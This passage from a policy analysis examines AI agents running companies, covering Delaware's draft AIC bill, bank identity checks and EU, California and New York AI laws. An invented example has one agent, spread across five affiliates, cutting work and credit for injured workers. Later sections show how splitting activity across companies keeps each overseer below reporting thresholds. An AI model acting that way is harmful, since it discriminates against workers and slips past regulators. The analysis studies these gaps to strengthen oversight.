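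The tax number is a reason to think a human may control Aineko. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) requires an applicant to name a "responsible party", a human who ultimately controls the company. BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to blockchain businesses, is enthusiastic about Manfred but recognizes the difficulty. The application either named a human, whether Conder or someone else, or contained information the IRS would consider inaccurate. If it named a human, the IRS would consider that person the controller, however much of the work Manfred does.

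Reports about Manfred's bank account are also hard to reconcile. BlockEden.xyz describes an insured account in the LLC's name, while JBizNews reports that Manfred's manifesto mentioned a bank account before the company was registered. If the manifesto was accurate, that account must have belonged to someone else at first.

ClawBank later announced that two of its agents had signed a contract for a logo. Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian* quotes Conder as saying, "I gave them one goal: find another legal entity, and buy or sell something." In that case, at least, a human chose the goal and the agents worked out how to reach it. The public evidence suggests that Manfred can complete company paperwork and perhaps run a small business, but it doesn't show that Aineko is a company without a human owner or controller.

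### A company for every agent

Meow, a financial technology company, sells a more conventional version of the idea. Its article *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) advertises a service in which an agent guides a customer through forming a company in any US state, opening a bank account, getting a payment card and sending a first invoice, all in one conversation. A few weeks later, *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC* (Crawford, 2026) recommended a separate company for each agent, with a parent company owning them all. Crawford says each company takes about fifteen minutes to set up.

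In this arrangement, the customer must still name a human beneficial owner and verify that person's identity through Plaid, a financial data company. Arvanaghi adds that by default an agent can't move money on its own. The customer decides which kinds of payment to allow and sets limits on them. The agent's actions appear in the same log as human ones.

Crawford gives three reasons for separate companies. First, the accounts are easier to follow. Second, a hijacked agent can spend only its own company's balance, which is a real safety benefit. Third, limited liability protects the owner's other companies, though it may leave an injured customer suing a company with very little money, the problem Shavell analyzed.

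Meow doesn't recommend the arrangement for everyone, and Crawford calls it excessive for a business with one agent, or with several agents that do the same work for the same customers. Where it does make sense, a small business could soon have a parent company and a dozen subsidiaries, a structure that once required a lawyer and weeks of work. Bookkeepers can combine the companies' accounts so that the owner sees everything in one report, but a customer or supplier of one subsidiary can't see the whole group this way.

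### Bank identity checks

Opening a bank account is probably the hardest step for a company without humans. Since 2018, US banks opening accounts for most companies have had to identify anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company and one person with significant responsibility for managing it. The company has to name that manager even if nobody owns 25 percent, so a company with no humans couldn't honestly provide the required information.

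Banks haven't always checked identities carefully. In research published in 2011, Sharman opened an online account for a Nevada company at one of the five largest US banks, which accepted a scan of his driver's license showing an old address. This was before the 2018 rule, but the bank still had the name of a real person whom investigators could have traced. An agent with no human behind it would have to use a false identity or find a human willing to let it use theirs, and either way someone would be deceiving the bank.

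### Ownership registers in the United States

At the start of 2021, the US Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, under which some 32 million companies were to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency, beginning in 2024. In 2018 LoPucki had thought such a requirement very unlikely, citing an estimate that an earlier bill had a 1 percent chance of passing.

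LoPucki's prediction became more accurate in March 2025, when the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners. Arbel and colleagues note that certain foreign companies still have to report, but don't have to name American owners. BlockEden.xyz treats the act as an obstacle for Manfred, though Aineko, as an Ohio company, would be exempt.

A Treasury rule created the exemption, and the act remains law, so a future administration could restore the duty without a vote in Congress. Until then, investigators trying to find out who owns an American LLC must usually ask its bank, the IRS or whoever formed it. Each may have a name on file, but investigators often need a court order or another legal basis to get it.

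### Identity checks in Britain and the European Union

Britain has moved in the opposite direction. In an August 2025 column for ACAMS Today, Knobel worried that software could enter a false name and address on the British form for creating a company. On November 18, 2025, Britain began requiring new company directors, and the people who own or control companies, to prove their identity. Existing directors had to do so over the next year. People can prove their identity online with a document such as a passport, or through a regulated firm such as an accountant.

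British law also requires every company to have at least one human director. An agent could fill in the forms and do most of the work, but a person would have to accept the role and its legal duties. Together, these requirements are close to the "minimum human" rule that Knobel wants, though he would also suspend online company formation until officials could reliably detect AI-generated videos.

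From July 10, 2027, a new European Union anti-money-laundering regulation will give member states common rules on who counts as a company's beneficial owner, normally anyone who owns at least 25 percent of it or controls it by other means. A company that can't identify such a person must say so and name its senior managers instead. A company run entirely by software would have nobody to name as owner or manager, which should alert a bank or registry that checks the answer.

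EU countries must also let people form private limited companies online, and Knobel notes that in Estonia this can take less than two hours. The new rules will therefore depend on how well banks and registries can verify people they never meet. European authorities have promised to issue guidelines on remote checks for financial firms by 2027.

All these checks can establish that a human exists and has agreed to be named, but they are much worse at establishing that the human is in control. BCCI's nominees were real people with real passports, yet they misled the Federal Reserve about who owned First American. Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human with real control over it, but they acknowledge that they haven't worked out how to stop people from taking money to pose as that human.

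Knobel suggests that countries require the named human to live where the company is formed, and require a licensed professional, who could lose that license, to confirm the person's identity. Making the named human liable for what the company does would help more, because someone who accepted a few hundred dollars to sign a form might decline if signing also made them liable for the actions of an agent they couldn't stop.

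## Delaware's draft law for companies run by AI

Delaware's draft bill would create a new kind of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), managed by an AI agent. Every AIC would need an owner and would dissolve if it lost one, so the bill wouldn't legalize the ownerless companies that Bayern described. During a trial period, the owner would have to be another Delaware company. Each AIC would therefore begin as a subsidiary in a corporate group, yet the bill has very few rules about groups.

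The plan dates from 2025, when Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI commission that "we have way more questions than any kind of answer," according to Government Technology. The state news service Delaware News reported that the commission would draft legislation by January 2026. The resulting draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated June 2. The local news outlet Spotlight Delaware reports that corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz was its principal drafter.

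Nobody had introduced the bill by November 19, 2026, Quinn reports, and supporters expect lawmakers to consider it in 2027. It would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax and fees. On October 26, James Comer, the Republican chair of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, asked Governor Matt Meyer for documents about safety assessments and industry involvement. Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to a federal law restricting state AI initiatives, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter, and no fuller reply appears to be public.

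### How an AIC would work

The bill would set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state can waive some of its rules. A Delaware company would apply to test one use of an AI agent. A committee with ten voting members, including the secretary of state, the attorney general and the chief justice, would normally decide within 30 days. A successful applicant would form an AIC, become its only owner ("member" in the bill) and have 24 months to finish the test. The sandbox would last 30 months, and the act would expire 36 months after enactment unless lawmakers extended it.

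Applicants could ask for a waiver of any Delaware law, regulation or license, though the agency that enforces a rule could refuse. The waiver would go to the applicant, an ordinary company, rather than to its AIC. The committee would need to word each waiver so that it covered the test but not the rest of the applicant's business.

The owner would choose the agent, which would run the company "without routine human supervision or intervention". The AIC could own property, make contracts and go to court. It could pursue any lawful business except banking, as long as it kept to a statement of purpose in its public filing. A Spotlight Delaware reporter asked Zeberkiewicz whether an AIC could run something as risky as a small nuclear power plant. He said "fair enough" but didn't think a company would do that in the real world.

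An AIC could test its service only with other organizations, not with individual consumers. Before doing business, it would have to disclose its owner's name, the test's end date and where to complain, and say that the state doesn't endorse it.

The agent would have to document every action in a signed record. The owner would have to keep the test's business records, including all of the agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after the test. If companies followed this rule, an investigator could read the messages behind a deal as well as the invoice.

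Applicants would also have to swear that they could terminate the agent and describe how they would stop it in an emergency. The secretary of state, or someone she appoints, would administer the sandbox. The administrator could suspend a test immediately and order the AIC to dissolve if there were reasonable grounds to believe that the owner was breaking the law or going beyond the approved test.

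Lawmakers would need to decide whether an AIC must close at the end of a normal test. The owner would have to stop offering the service within 60 days, but the bill doesn't list the end of a test among the events that dissolve an AIC, and it gives AICs "perpetual duration", subject to other state law.

### What the owner could lose

The bill protects the owner of an AIC that is "adequately capitalized". The secretary of state would set a minimum amount of capital, which the AIC would have to hold in cash or securities it could sell quickly. Its total assets would have to exceed its debts by more than that minimum. It would also need to have enough capital for its line of business and be able to pay its debts on time.

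People harmed by a subsidiary sometimes argue that it was merely its parent's instrument or acted as its agent. Under section 81-303, neither argument would be enough on its own if the AIC was adequately capitalized when it acted. A victim might therefore have to reconstruct the AIC's finances on the day it acted from the AIC's own books. The committee could make this easier by requiring capital figures in each of the regular reports it has the power to demand.

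An owner would still be liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, which the bill defines to include conduct the owner should have known was of a prohibited kind. It would also be liable if it allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose. The bill also preserves liability under other laws for the owner's own conduct, so a parent that carelessly chose or instructed an agent could still face the kind of claim that Vedanta faced over its Zambian mine.

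Another clause could undo much of the protection by requiring the owner to add capital whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalized. The AIC's creditors can enforce this duty. Suppose an AIC has $3 million in assets, no debts and a required minimum of $1 million, and a customer wins $10 million from it in court. The AIC now needs more than $11 million in assets, so on a literal reading its owner must add more than $8 million. The drafters probably didn't intend this, since section 81-303 also makes an AIC's debts its own, but a court would have to reconcile the two clauses.

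Even on the literal reading, the duty falls only on the company that directly owns the AIC. If that company is an LLC with $2 million, the customer can collect at most $5 million, however rich the LLC's parent is. Applicants must prove that they are adequately capitalized themselves, but the bill defines that term only for AICs and has no continuing test for the owner. The committee can attach conditions to an approval, so it could require a guarantee from the parent.

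This may explain why critics have faulted the shield for opposite reasons. Andrew Baker, a law professor at UC Berkeley, told the Financial Times that it seemed too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot. Jenkins (2026) notes in *Alternative Entities* that Ann Lipton, on the Business Law Prof Blog, questions whether it would protect owners as intended. Both could be right, because the shield might fail to protect a wealthy owner but protect a group well if it owned its AIC through a company with very little money.

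### Building a group around AICs

Section 81-201 bars an AIC from being the member of another AIC. This would stop an agent from building a simple chain in which each AIC owns the next, which is one version of LoPucki's worry about algorithms that form more companies. But several other clauses could still allow a corporate group.

The draft law does not cap the number of AICs that one company may own. Each use of an agent needs a separate application, so a company with six ideas could own six AICs, and its affiliates could apply for more. Separate applications let the committee examine each test closely, but it has no duty to consider them together, even if six modest tests would add up to a large operation under one parent.

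An AIC could probably also own ordinary companies. Section 81-204 lets it do whatever is "necessary or convenient" for its stated purpose, and no clause expressly forbids buying or forming a subsidiary. An ordinary subsidiary wouldn't need "AIC" in its name, and the rules on disclosure and signed records wouldn't clearly apply to it. Section 81-201 bans an AIC from directly owning another AIC, but it doesn't clearly ban owning one through an ordinary company. Lawmakers could extend the ban to indirect ownership and require the committee's approval before an AIC acquires any company.

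The committee might not learn about such a structure from the application. The form must ask for the applicant's contact details and the legal history of the applicant and its key staff, but it need not ask about owners or affiliates. The committee may ask for more, including details of the group, but it doesn't have to. The public filing names the AIC's direct owner and "may not include other information", so a parent company above that owner would be left out even if it wanted to be listed.

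Ownership could also change during a test, because an owner may sell its whole interest in an AIC to another eligible owner by amending the company's documents. The draft does not expressly require the committee to approve the buyer, although the sandbox rules are written as if an approved applicant owns the AIC. Requiring approval before the sale would remove the doubt.

### What each party could see

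The administrator would have much better access to an AIC's records than most regulators have to an ordinary company's. Its access would be weaker where the AIC's business involved other companies in the group.

| | Could see | Might not see |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox administrator | The owner's and AIC's records of the test, on request | Records held only by the owner's parent or affiliates |
| Owner | Any record the AIC keeps | What the same agent does for companies outside its control |
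| Customer or supplier | The owner's name and the test's registration number and end date | Who owns the owner, or how much capital the AIC has |
| Public | The AIC's name, direct owner and purpose | The application, periodic reports and results of investigations |
| Other regulators | What Delaware decides to share | Everything else in Delaware's files |

The bill does not require an AIC or its owner to report on affiliates or dealings with them. If an AIC bought all its computing power from a sister company, the administrator could find the purchases in the AIC's records but would have no clear right to see the sister company's records of them. A short clause could give the administrator access to affiliates' records of any dealings with an AIC.

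Section 8011 lets Delaware share confidential records with federal agencies, other state agencies and foreign authorities that supervise the applicant or owner. Section 8012 lets the committee make agreements with regulators elsewhere. These powers are useful, but Delaware could still withhold its records, as the Bank of England did with BCCI. The Basel Committee's principles are stricter because they require sharing.

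The agreements could also let AICs operate in other jurisdictions, and let Delaware accept companies that those jurisdictions have authorized. Delaware would then rely partly on another regulator's work, as bank supervisors once relied on Luxembourg's. It would need to check that the other regulator actually supervised the companies it authorized.

The public would see much less because, as Quinn points out, the bill would exempt many records from Delaware's freedom of information law, which raises questions about accountability. Bank supervisors also keep many records confidential, and companies would probably disclose less to the administrator if competitors could read what they disclosed. The secrecy is more troubling because the state's administrative procedure law, including its provision for judicial review, wouldn't apply to the committee's decisions. The committee would have to publish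 a final report, but could wait up to six months after the last test.

### One agent in charge of two AICs

The bill doesn't limit an agent to one AIC. If the same agent managed one AIC that sells computing time and another that buys it, the bill's rules about knowledge and intent would matter a great deal.

Under section 81-103, courts would presume that an agent and its AIC know any fact that the agent possesses, retains or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. They would also presume that the agent intended its actions and the consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would foresee. These presumptions would partly answer Kanojia's concern about judging an agent's state of mind, but they would not apply to the AIC's owner.

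If the agent learned while working for A that its computers were failing, a customer of B could argue that B knew as well. That would help victims, because the group couldn't use the boundary between the two companies to deny knowledge. But the argument works only if A and B have the same agent. The bill defines an agent as "a software system", which doesn't settle whether two running copies with separate memories are one agent or two. If they are two, B might not be presumed to know what A's copy learned, even though both copies use the same model and instructions.

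The presumption about intent raises a similar problem. Suppose the actions of A and B are harmless separately but together predictably cause damage. If one agent took them all, a court could presume that it intended the damage, and could perhaps attribute that intent to both companies. If two agents took them, the court could presume intent only if each agent could foresee what the other would do.

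Each AIC's operating agreement must summarize its agent's structure, abilities and training. The administrator could compare these summaries to find agents that work for more than one AIC, but AICs don't have to file the agreements, and two summaries might describe the same system in different words. Requiring each AIC to name every other company its agent works for would be more reliable.

The agent would also be on both sides of A's contract with B. The companies' disclosures to each other would name their owners but not the agent they share. An owner has a duty of loyalty and care to its AIC, but a company that owned both A and B might benefit from a price that hurt B. Only the owner can sue in B's name. B's creditors could still ask a court to dissolve B for cause, or enforce the owner's duty to add capital.

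The bill's limit on distributions has a related weakness. An AIC can't make a distribution that would leave it without adequate capital, but the bill defines a distribution as a transfer to the owner, so the limit wouldn't apply if B overpaid its sister company A. Other laws let courts reverse some transfers that cheat creditors, but extending the limit to payments that favor affiliates would let the administrator act sooner.

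Two AICs would still be easier to oversee than an AIC and an ordinary affiliate. The administrator could obtain both AICs' records and match A's sales with B's purchases, which investigators often couldn't do at BCCI. If B were an ordinary company, Delaware might get only A's records.

Shutting down the agent would be harder than the bill seems to assume. If it behaved dangerously at A, the administrator could suspend A's test, but that wouldn't automatically stop the copy at B. The administrator would need separate grounds to act against B's owner, and would have no sandbox powers over copies working for ordinary affiliates. An owner that terminated the agent at either AIC would have to run that company itself and appoint a new agent within 30 days. An owner with several AICs might have to take over all of them at once, so the committee should ask for a plan for that situation.

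### The case for the bill and its critics

The fullest public defense of the proposal is *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). John Nay is the chief executive of Norm Ai, which sells AI compliance software. He and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban on businesses run by AI is unlikely to succeed. They say a legal identity would make an agent's actions visible and give victims someone to sue. Without an accountable legal home in the United States, they warn, such businesses will move offshore and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that studied the idea, told its members that Morgan Stanley was already giving agents access to stock trading platforms.

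Their argument is strongest when an AIC is compared with an ordinary LLC, which would be harder to supervise. The owner of an LLC can already let an agent run most of the business, generally without a state-set minimum of capital, a signed record of each action or a warning to customers.

But nobody would have to use one. Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield was the incentive to join, while Jenkins asks why anyone would want a company designed to protect the owners of a dangerous AI. A business that wanted to avoid scrutiny could stay with an ordinary LLC, and the bill would also let it leave the sandbox early. The SEC's voluntary supervision of investment banks had a similar weakness. The trial would therefore produce evidence mostly about companies willing to be watched, and lawmakers should be cautious about applying it to other companies.

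The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026) also objects that the public case for the plan came from the official who would run the program and the founder of Norm Ai, a firm that helped design it. Fortune first published their article as *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (2026). A day later it dropped the company from the headline but left the text unchanged, including the statement that Norm Ai leads a partnership developing "the framework for industry engagement with AICs". This gives Comer a good reason to ask what the company contributed and what it stands to gain, though it doesn't establish that Norm Ai wrote the bill, which predates the article by six weeks and had a different principal drafter.

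The state has its own financial interest. Taxes and fees from companies supply more than $2 billion a year, about a third of Delaware's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year. The secretary of state would chair the committee that admits AICs, appoint two of its members and set the minimum capital. A low minimum would probably attract more companies and more fees, but would leave less money for anyone they harmed.

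## What each overseer sees when one agent works through several companies

Delaware's bill is still a draft, but the European Union, California and New York have already passed AI laws. All three mention corporate groups, mainly to decide which companies are large enough to regulate or which authority should regulate them. None requires a group to report on AI use across all its companies.

### Providers, deployers and intended purpose in the EU

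The EU's AI Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems* defines a provider as a person, company or public body that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system for anything other than private purposes. Each definition applies to one legal person at a time, so five sister companies that use the same agent are five deployers. A provider can't avoid the Act by moving abroad, because the scope set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes providers in other countries that put their systems on the EU market.

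The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider has specified. The same software is usually high-risk if it is intended for screening job applicants or judging whether someone can repay a loan, but not if it is intended for writing newsletters. An agent could therefore face strict rules at one company and very light ones at its affiliate.

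A company that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then normally hand over information, including documentation and known ways the system can fail (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a readable copy of this year's amendments). The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with its model supplier covering the information and technical access the provider needs. These duties cover information sharing between suppliers and their customers, but not between two sister companies that are both customers.

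If a high-risk system causes a serious incident, its provider must normally report the incident within 15 days to the authority in the country where it happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. National authorities must pass these reports on to the European Commission, which could compare them but would receive nothing about problems that no provider had treated as serious incidents.

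Most of this is still in the future. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Incident reporting will in practice be delayed too, because the postponed rules include those that define a high-risk system.

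Systems already in use on those dates, and later copies of the same type and model, stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. An authority will therefore need to know when the first copy went into use and whether the design has changed since. That may be hard to establish for an agent whose underlying model changes every few months.

### The AI Office and the developer's group

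The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models such as those behind most chatbots and agents. It could already supervise a system built on such a model if one provider had developed both. The 2026 amendments gave it sole charge of these systems and extended the rule to cases where the model and the system come from two providers in the "same undertaking".

In EU competition law, an undertaking can include a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls, as in *Akzo Nobel*. The word probably has a similar meaning here, though the European Parliament's proposed wording, "group of undertakings", would have been clearer. Either way, a developer can't remove its agent from the AI Office's authority by having a subsidiary sell it.

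This test concerns the developer's group, not the customer's. If an unrelated manufacturer deploys the agent in forty subsidiaries, the AI Office supervises the agent's provider, but national authorities still oversee each subsidiary's own duties. The amendments also leave national authorities in charge of several kinds of system, including those in regulated products and critical infrastructure, and many that financial institutions provide.

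Reports of serious incidents involving systems the AI Office oversees go to that office instead of a national authority. The office must promptly inform the country where the provider is based, but the new paragraph doesn't require it to inform the country where the incident happened. If an Irish provider's agent harmed people in Poland, the Polish authority might have to find out another way. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

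Once the AI Office opens a case, it can enter business premises, copy records, and order a company to explain its systems and keep data. But it may use what it collects this way only for the purposes of the AI Act, so it couldn't freely pass a file to a tax authority or a bank supervisor for their own work.

The Act also has a minor rule that takes account of the whole group. Small companies may use a simplified quality management system, but only if they have no partner or linked enterprises. A large group therefore can't qualify by putting its AI in a tiny subsidiary.

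### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law adds duties for "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company that trains a model and earns only $50 million from licensing it to sister companies would still count as large if those companies earned $900 million from customers, because the test includes affiliates' revenue.

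Under SB 53, the developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. An affiliate that sells or uses the model has no such duty unless it is also a frontier developer. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a "third party" but doesn't specify whether a sister company is one. If it isn't, the sister company's use of the model might count as internal use. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of internal use and normally send the state a summary of their assessments every three months.

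SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident". If an agent caused $300 million of damage at each of five companies, the $1.5 billion total would count as catastrophic only if the state treated it as one incident rather than five.

New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original on December 19, 2025, and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million in total. The amended law instead uses California's revenue test, which counts affiliates' revenue.

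RAISE takes effect on January 1, 2027. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe it has happened. Large developers that break the main rules face penalties of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. Registration opened on November 10, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit a week later.

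RAISE goes slightly further than SB 53 on groups. Its definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which might let the state treat affiliates that train a model together as one developer. It also requires large developers to disclose their owners. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a developer must list every owner of at least 5 percent if it or its ultimate parent is privately held, but only owners of at least 50 percent if the owner or ultimate parent is publicly traded. The state will learn who owns the developer, but the list doesn't have to include its sister companies.

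The office that receives incident reports is in New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The department could therefore hold both an AI developer's incident report and the files of a bank that uses that developer's model. The office may also share reports with other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Sharing will matter more once Illinois's law starts in 2027.

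| Law | Who has the main duties | Where the group counts | Where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider and deployer of each system | Deciding whether the AI Office is in charge; relief for small companies | Incident reports; a customer's use of one agent in several subsidiaries |
| SB 53 | The company that trained the model | The $500 million revenue test | Incident reports |
| RAISE Act | The company that trained the model | The revenue test; disclosure of owners; people acting in concert | Incident reports; sister companies |

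Neither state's law imposes duties on a business that only uses another company's model, so a group could run hundreds of such agents in California and New York without having to report to either state under these laws.

### An invented group with one agent

The following example is invented. In 2028 a Spanish holding company owns four agencies that supply temporary workers, one each in Spain, Portugal, Italy and Poland. It also owns a Spanish lender that gives workers advances on their wages. Early that year, the group puts one AI agent in charge of daily business at all five companies.

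The agent runs on a model from developer X at the Spanish, Portuguese and Italian agencies, and on one from developer Y at the Polish agency and the lender. All the copies share instructions and a record of how reliable each worker has been. Each company put its own version into use under its own name, so each is both a provider and a deployer under the AI Act. The group has no ownership link to either developer.

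The agent finds that workers who report injuries tend to miss more shifts later. The agencies start offering these workers less work, and the lender starts rejecting their requests for advances. Nobody told the agent to do this, and nobody is trying to hide it.

| Overseer | What it can see | What it can't see, or doesn't look at |
|---|---|---|
| National AI authorities | The agency in their own country | The agencies in other countries, unless another authority shares its files |
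| Spanish financial regulator | The lender, including how it uses the agent | How the agencies assign shifts |
| Bank of the two Spanish companies | Their payments and their common owner | The agent's reasons; the three foreign companies |
| Developer X | Requests from three customer accounts | The Polish agency and the lender; who owns its customers, unless someone tells it |
| Developer Y | Requests from two customer accounts | The other three agencies; who owns its customers, unless someone tells it |
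| Parent's board | Anything it asks for | Complaints, because its regular reports cover only revenue and costs |

Even the two Spanish companies have different AI overseers, because the Act normally puts a country's financial regulator in charge of a licensed lender's high-risk systems. The AI Office oversees the two developers' models but not the group's systems, because neither developer belongs to the group. If SB 53 and RAISE cover the developers, they have nothing to report, because lost shifts are much less serious than a catastrophe.

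Technical standards for agents don't solve this problem. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that current protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the action. In the example, the company responsible for each action is easy to find. Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identity for this kind of link between an AI's action and a person who answers for it, and "thick" identity for identifying an agent as a lasting unit with its own goals. An overseer here needs something like thick identity to recognize that five companies' systems are all acting on the same idea about injured workers.

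The board has by far the best access. But *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that directors are often unaware of agents that staff use without approval, so another board might not know what to ask.

### A threshold that no company reaches

Suppose a law requires a company to report to its regulator if it receives 10 serious complaints about an AI agent in a quarter. If each of the five companies receives 6, none has to report, although the group has received 30. The group could receive up to 45 complaints, 9 at each company, without any company having to report.

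Lowering the threshold to 2 complaints for each company, which is the group's limit of 10 divided by five, would require the regulator to read a great many reports about companies with nothing wrong. Most companies receive some complaints in a normal quarter. If an ordinary company of this size averages 3 a quarter, and complaints arrive independently, it will receive at least 2 in about 80 percent of quarters.

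A regulator can spot an unusual number of complaints much more easily by adding them up across the group. An ordinary company that averages 3 complaints a quarter will receive 6 or more by chance about once in 12 quarters, so a regulator with only one company's figures could reasonably attribute them to bad luck. An ordinary group of five such companies averages 15 complaints a quarter, and will receive 30 or more, an average of at least 6 per company, by chance only about once in 2,400 quarters.

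The AI Act has no such threshold. A single serious incident is enough to require a report, and unlawful discrimination against an injured worker could count as one. But a provider has to report only once it has established that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have caused it. Each company, seeing only six complaints, might honestly doubt that its agent was responsible, though the connection with injuries would be much easier to see across all 30.

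### Weak signals in separate data

The same problem arises without a threshold, whenever an overseer has to tell a real effect from normal variation. Suppose an agent has a total effect S, such as a number of extra rejections, spread evenly over n companies. Each company's figures also vary at random by a typical amount s, independently of the other companies' figures.

An overseer of one company sees an effect of S/n against noise of s, a ratio of S/(n s). Someone who adds up all the companies' figures sees the whole effect S. The noise grows too, but only to s√n, because random highs at some companies partly cancel random lows at others. The ratio is therefore S/(s√n), √n times the ratio for one company.

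If S = 6s, the ratios are as follows.

| Number of companies | One company's figures | All figures added together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| 36 | 0.17 | 1.0 |

Suppose overseers investigate any figure at least 2s above normal, or 2s√n for the combined total, and the noise follows a bell curve. With nine companies, someone who looks at the total will notice the effect half the time, while an overseer of one company will notice it about 9 percent of the time.

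With nine separate overseers, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one will notice something. But nine companies with nothing wrong would set off at least one false alarm in 19 percent of quarters, compared with about 2 percent for the combined total. A lone alarm would therefore be weak evidence, and the overseer who raised it might well close the case if the next quarter looked normal.

Pooling helps less if the companies' figures rise and fall together, as they might if a recession increased complaints at every agency. If the correlation between any two of the nine companies is 0.3, the combined ratio falls from 2.0 to about 1.1. The overseer also has to combine the right companies. Even if the figures are uncorrelated, adding 27 unaffected companies to the nine would reduce the ratio from 2.0 to 1.0, so collecting every company's data works much less well than knowing which companies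 share an agent.

### How money-laundering law treats splitting

The threshold problem has existed in money-laundering law for decades, because customers can split a large payment into small ones. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. A bank must add up all the cash deposits it knows were made by or for the same person in a day, across all its branches, and do the same for withdrawals. The EU's rules also count linked transactions together.

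In 2012, the US Treasury's FinCEN advised banks to presume that separately incorporated businesses with a common owner are independent. But banks should add the businesses' cash together if they know that the businesses don't operate separately, for example because they share staff and premises or because one repeatedly pays another's bills. A regulator could treat a shared agent much like shared staff, as a reason to count companies together.

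American law also makes it a crime, called structuring, to split a transaction to avoid a report, even if the money is legal. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler who owed a Nevada casino $160,000 had gone from bank to bank buying checks for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the government hadn't proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors must still prove that the person meant to avoid the report.

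A rule that adds up complaints or transactions doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, so it would cover the invented group, where nobody meant to avoid a report. An offense of deliberate splitting would deter managers from dividing an agent's work among companies to stay below a threshold, but it would be hard to apply if the agent had divided the work itself, for efficiency or for reasons nobody could reconstruct. Delaware's draft would presume that an agent intended the foreseeable results of its actions, which could help in a case against an AIC but not against an ordinary subsidiary.

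Adding transactions together also has drawbacks. American banks file more than 20 million cash reports a year, mostly about lawful business, and a bank can combine only the transactions it knows about. Investigators rely on FinCEN's central database of reports to connect deposits at different banks. AI regulators have nothing comparable for agents that work in several companies.

### Where the example breaks down

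Several ordinary changes to the example would make the pattern much easier to find. If all five companies used developer X, its logs would cover every request the agent made to its model. X would still have to realize that the five accounts belonged together and get permission to examine the logs. Under some business contracts, the developer doesn't keep the customer's data. X also wouldn't see complaints that workers sent directly to the companies, though it might notice that the agent kept mentioning injuries when it explained its choices.

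The gap would also narrow if the parent had built one system and supplied it to all five companies under its own name. The parent would then be the provider, and the AI Act would require it to keep collecting information about the system's performance wherever it was in use. One team could then receive all 30 complaints. Many real groups would probably choose this arrangement, since one system is cheaper to build and maintain than five. But the parent would still be checking its own product, so an outside overseer would need the right to see its findings.

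The parent's board could find the pattern without any new law by asking for one table of complaints from all the subsidiaries. Unlike BCCI's managers, these directors have no fraud to hide, but they haven't asked for the table.

Combined figures can also hide a problem at one company, as Lehman's collapse showed. If the agent's whole effect of 6s occurred at one of nine companies, that company's overseer would see a ratio of 6.0, while someone looking only at the total would see 2.0.

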